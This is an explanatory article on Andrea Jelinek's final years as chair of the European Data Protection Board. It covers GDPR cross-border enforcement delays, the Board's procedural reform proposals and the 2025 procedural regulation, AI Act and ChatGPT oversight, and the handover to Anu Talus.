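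The ICCL also calculated how often the Board had overruled Ireland in EU cases. It first put the figure at 75%, then lowered it to 67% in the updated version of *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023), because the Board had reclassified one decision in its register. The percentage is based on very few cases, since one decision changed it by eight points, but it does show that other authorities repeatedly wanted tougher action than Ireland proposed.

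Jelinek told Statieva in 2019 that the delays arose because cross-border cases took a lot of time and staff. Authorities had to investigate, follow different national procedural rules and share information with each other. She later called for common procedural rules. The Commission also saw obstacles to cross-border cooperation, and most authorities told the Board in 2023 that they did not have enough resources.

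The ICCL did not accept that lack of money was the main cause. The authorities' combined budget had reached €337.6 million, and Ireland's had risen to the fifth largest in the European Economic Area. This weakens the argument about resources in the country where it mattered most, although Ireland's budget may still be small for an authority responsible for so many of the biggest companies.

The Meta case gives more support to her point about procedure. It took 32 months from the opening of the inquiry to the final decision. Meta's court challenge took up about eight of those months, and the Irish investigation and draft another 14. The authorities then spent more than six months on objections, replies and Meta's comments. The Board needed less than three months. The underlying dispute dated from June 2013, when the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems first complained about Facebook's transfers.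 His organisation, noyb, called the case an example of enforcement not working.

Jelinek could do little about the longest stages. The GDPR sets deadlines in weeks or months for objections, for the Board's ruling and for the final decision, but it only requires the lead authority to submit its draft "without delay". She was responsible for keeping the Board on schedule but could not set a deadline for Ireland. If a lead authority failed to act and the matter was urgent, any other authority, including her own in Vienna, could ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. The Board had issued only one such decision by May 2023.

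## How did her term end, and what did Anu Talus take over?

Jelinek's term as chair ended on 25 May 2023 with two large matters unfinished. National authorities still handled cross-border cases under different procedural rules, and they had only begun to deal with ChatGPT and similar AI systems. Jelinek discussed both in an interview with Euractiv's technology podcast at the end of her term. IAPP's summary of the interview, *Jelinek reflects on time as EDPB chair*, lists a unified approach to enforcement among the remaining challenges.

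### The Vienna statement

In April 2022 Jelinek presided over a two-day meeting of the Board's members in Vienna on how to enforce the GDPR better. In the EDPB's *DPAs decide on closer cooperation for strategic files* (2022), she pointed out that the Board had already endorsed or adopted 57 guidelines, and she now wanted "strong and swift enforcement".

The members set out their plans in the EDPB's *Statement on enforcement cooperation* (2022). They would regularly choose cross-border cases of strategic importance, such as those that affect many people or involve a problem that recurs in several countries. Each case would get an action plan with a fixed timeline. The authorities would share information early and could investigate together in small groups. They also wanted to agree on enforcement priorities every year.

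The lead authority would still direct the action plan, so the other authorities gained no new power over a slow lead authority. But the Board did follow up, and by July 2022 it had adopted criteria for strategic cases and selected the first pilot cases (EDPB, 2022). That year the authorities also carried out their first annual joint check, on public bodies' use of cloud services. Wagner and Mayrhofer (2023), in *Fünf Jahre DSGVO*, report that the 2023 check dealt with data protection officers, whom Jelinek had long considered important.

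### Thirteen proposals for Brussels

In Vienna the members had also promised to list national procedural rules that EU law could harmonise. The Board adopted this "wish list" on 10 October 2022, and Jelinek sent it to Didier Reynders, the European commissioner for justice, the same day.

In her covering letter, Jelinek (2022) wrote that it was too early to revise the GDPR itself, but she considered common procedural rules a priority because differences between countries could make cooperation harder. The authorities could not remove these differences themselves. In the EDPB's *70th Plenary meeting* (2022), she spoke of "obstacles beyond our remit" that might require legislation.

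The list contains thirteen proposals, although the numbering runs to 14 because there is no number 12. Its examples show how much the rules varied:

- Austria and Ireland gave people who complained a right to be heard, while the Czech Republic, France and Sweden did not.
- In some countries an email was enough to make a complaint, while in others a complaint without a signature was inadmissible.
- The Austrian and Irish authorities heard the parties before they sent a draft decision to the other authorities. The Finnish and Portuguese authorities did so afterwards.

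The Board preferred the Austrian and Irish order because a company heard only after the draft has gone out may have little chance of changing it.

The Board also wanted deadlines for many steps that had none, from deciding whether a complaint was admissible to issuing the draft decision. It asked for consequences if an authority missed them. Without either, Jelinek had been able to do little about slow investigations.

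### What became law

The European Commission announced in its work programme of 18 October 2022 that it would propose such a law. Jelinek had sent her letter only eight days earlier, so the letter alone is unlikely to have prompted the decision, although the Board had announced its list in April. Wagner and Mayrhofer, who worked for Jelinek's authority, nevertheless describe the proposal as a response to the list.

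The list's influence on the proposal's content is easier to show. The Commission published the proposal on 4 July 2023, six weeks after Jelinek's term as chair ended. That October, her successor, Anu Talus, told a European Parliament committee that the proposal took up most of the Board's requests, as Seynaeve reported in *EDPB calls on MEPs to quickly adopt new rules to strengthen GDPR*.

The result was the European Parliament and Council's regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). The table compares some of its main provisions with the list.

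| The Board's request in 2022 | The regulation of 2025 |
|---|---|
| The same conditions for accepting complaints everywhere | One short list of required information, but national rules on matters such as language and signatures still apply |
| No second check of admissibility by the lead authority | The decision of the authority that received the complaint binds the lead authority |
| Clear rights for people who complain | They can comment on preliminary findings, and before an authority rejects their complaint |
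| A hearing before the draft decision circulates | The company has three to six weeks to respond to preliminary findings before the draft |
| Rules on access to the file | Access on request, except to confidential information and correspondence between authorities |
| Rules on amicable settlements | An authority can close some complaints early once the violation has ended, unless the person objects within four weeks |
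| A list of information that authorities must share | A list of documents and other information, normally to be shared within a week |
| Deadlines for more steps | Among others, 15 months for the lead authority's draft decision, extendable once by up to 12 months |

The law only partly met some of the Board's requests. The rule on signatures, for example, keeps one of the differences the Board had complained about. The Board had also wanted the law to define when an authority should reject a complaint, but the articles on rejection set out the procedure and the person's right to respond, not the grounds.

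The deadline for draft decisions matters most for the slow cases. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states added it to the Commission's proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement of the General Data*. It is not especially strict. In the Meta data-transfer case, Ireland circulated a draft about 22 months after opening its inquiry. If the limit were counted from the opening of the inquiry, Ireland would have exceeded the normal limit but not the extended one.

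A decision made after the deadline is still valid, but a court must take the delay into account when someone sues an authority for not handling a complaint. If the lead authority misses even an extended deadline, another authority that has warned that action is needed can take provisional measures in its own country.

Another change may do more to prevent long disputes. In complex cases, the lead authority must send the others a summary of the key issues within three months of confirming that it is in charge. Where possible, this includes the measures it is considering. Disagreements like the one over fining Meta could then surface much earlier. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) still expects that complaints could take a long time to resolve because so many parties are involved.

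The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027, as Pingen (2026) notes in *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. The new rules on complaints and investigations do not cover investigations already under way, so their effect on the largest cases will take years to show.

### Artificial intelligence

The Vienna statement also called for a clear division of powers between data protection authorities and the regulators that would enforce the EU's new digital laws, including the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021.

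In a joint opinion on the draft that June, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had asked for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in public places, whether by face, voice or gait. They also wanted to ban all social scoring, most emotion recognition, and systems that use biometric data to sort people by characteristics such as ethnicity or sexual orientation. Jelinek and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the Supervisor, warned in a joint statement that remote biometric identification would mean the end of anonymity in public places.

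The opinion was not binding, and lawmakers followed it only in part. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans social scoring and restricts emotion recognition at work and in education. It also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people. Lawmakers did not adopt the general ban that Jelinek and Wiewiórowski had called for.

In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority opened proceedings against OpenAI, the operator of ChatGPT, and the service was temporarily unavailable in Italy. Other authorities then began their own investigations. OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU at the time, so the one-stop-shop did not apply and each authority could reach its own conclusions.

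In April 2023, about six weeks before Jelinek's term ended, the Board set up a task force to coordinate this work. Andreas Zavadil wrote in the Austrian authority's newsletter that the task force was meant to ensure a consistent interpretation of the GDPR in the investigations, and that the Austrian authority had a leading role. By the time he wrote, it had met twice and prepared a standard set of questions about AI systems and ChatGPT. It could not fine OpenAI or decide a case.

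The task force produced its main results under Talus. In a May 2024 report, published while the national investigations continued, it took the preliminary view that OpenAI could not shift responsibility for complying with the GDPR to its users, and that it should tell them ChatGPT's answers might be wrong. In December 2024 the Board followed with a broader opinion on using personal data to develop AI models. The Board has also worked with the Commission on joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. They planned to publish these in 2026, according to *Clarity in action*, the EDPB's annual report for 2025.

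### A contested election

The GDPR would have allowed Jelinek a second term as chair, but she decided not to stand again. Her deputy in Vienna, Matthias Schmidl, reported this in a farewell article (Schmidl (2023), in *Verabschiedung Dr. Andrea Jelinek*) and noted that she had received no extra pay or staff for chairing the Board.

Schmidl described Jelinek as the face of European data protection, but he had worked under her for almost ten years and was writing to say goodbye, so his praise is not independent evidence of her influence. After the July 2020 court ruling on data transfers to the United States, the US commerce secretary personally sought talks with her, which shows that the US government considered the chair worth talking to.

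Three heads of national authorities presented themselves to the members as candidates for chair on 26 April 2023 (EDPB, 2023). Two of them, Ventsislav Karadjov of Bulgaria and Aleid Wolfsen of the Netherlands, were Jelinek's deputies, and Karadjov had been her rival in 2018. The third, Anu Talus, did not already hold one of the Board's top posts.

The members voted by secret ballot on 25 May, and Talus won in the second round. The sources agree that she received 19 votes, but EDPB's *Anu Talus elected new Chair of the European Data Protection Board* (2023) puts the total at 27, while Wagner and Mayrhofer put it at 25. Neither explains the difference, but 19 votes would be a clear majority either way. Irene Loizidou Nikolaidou of Cyprus replaced Karadjov as deputy chair.

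### Talus and her priorities

Talus had been Finland's data protection ombudsman, the head of its national authority, since 2020. Before joining the authority, she spent more than ten years at the Finnish Ministry of Justice. There she represented Finland in the GDPR negotiations and led the regulation's implementation in Finland, according to the EDPB's *Biography Anu Talus, Chair European Data Protection Board*. She had also worked on international data transfers at the European Commission. Unlike Jelinek, Talus had specialised in data protection before she led an authority.

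On the day of her election, Talus stressed that some of the EU's new digital laws overlapped with the GDPR. She wanted the rules to be consistent and the Board to keep its powers. This had also been one of the concerns in the Vienna statement.

In October 2023 Talus asked the European Parliament to adopt the procedural regulation quickly, but with changes. She wanted authorities to see each other's preliminary findings before the company did, and the final text provides for this. She also wanted them to remain free to object to the scope of an investigation, but the regulation allows this only in limited circumstances, once the authorities have had a chance to settle the scope. She warned that enforcement would suffer if the Board did not receive enough money for 2024.

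Talus also inherited lawsuits. In 2025 the Board was a party to 15 cases before the EU courts, ten of which dated from 2023. Meta had brought three of those ten and the Irish authority another three. In some of the cases, Talus's secretariat had to defend decisions that the Board had taken under Jelinek.

In July 2025 Talus hosted a two-day meeting in Helsinki, much as Jelinek had in Vienna. The members again discussed consistent enforcement, but put more emphasis on making the GDPR easier to follow, especially for small organisations. They promised templates, checklists and clearer guidance. Later that year the Commission proposed simplifying the EU's digital laws. The Board supported some changes but strongly opposed narrowing the definition of personal data.

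The Board's biography lists Talus as its current chair. Her five-year term runs until May 2028.

### Retirement from the Austrian authority

After handing over the Board, Jelinek remained head of the Austrian authority for four more months and retired on 30 September 2023, three months before her second term was due to expire. The government had advertised her post on 17 April, for a term starting on 1 October at the earliest, so her decision to leave probably came well before the Board elected her successor.

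Schmidl, Jelinek's deputy, stood in when she left. On 19 December Justice Minister Alma Zadić asked the cabinet to propose him as the new head. According to the government paper, Bundeskanzleramt's *Bestellung des Leiters der Datenschutzbehörde sowie der stellvertretenden Leiterin der Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), he had worked at the Supreme Administrative Court and in the Federal Chancellery before joining the office of the old Datenschutzkommission in November 2012. Zadić noted that he had often acted very independently when standing in for Jelinek. The 2018 paper on her reappointment had also credited him with a substantial share of the work.

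Schmidl took office on 1 January 2024 for a five-year term. His deputy was Elisabeth Wagner, who had helped Jelinek chair the Working Party and then the Board from February 2018 to May 2023. At a reception in February, Schmidl said he wanted to work more closely with other Austrian regulators and with authorities in neighbouring countries (Datenschutzbehörde, 2024). He also had to prepare the authority to start advising public bodies in September 2025 on Austria's new freedom of information law.
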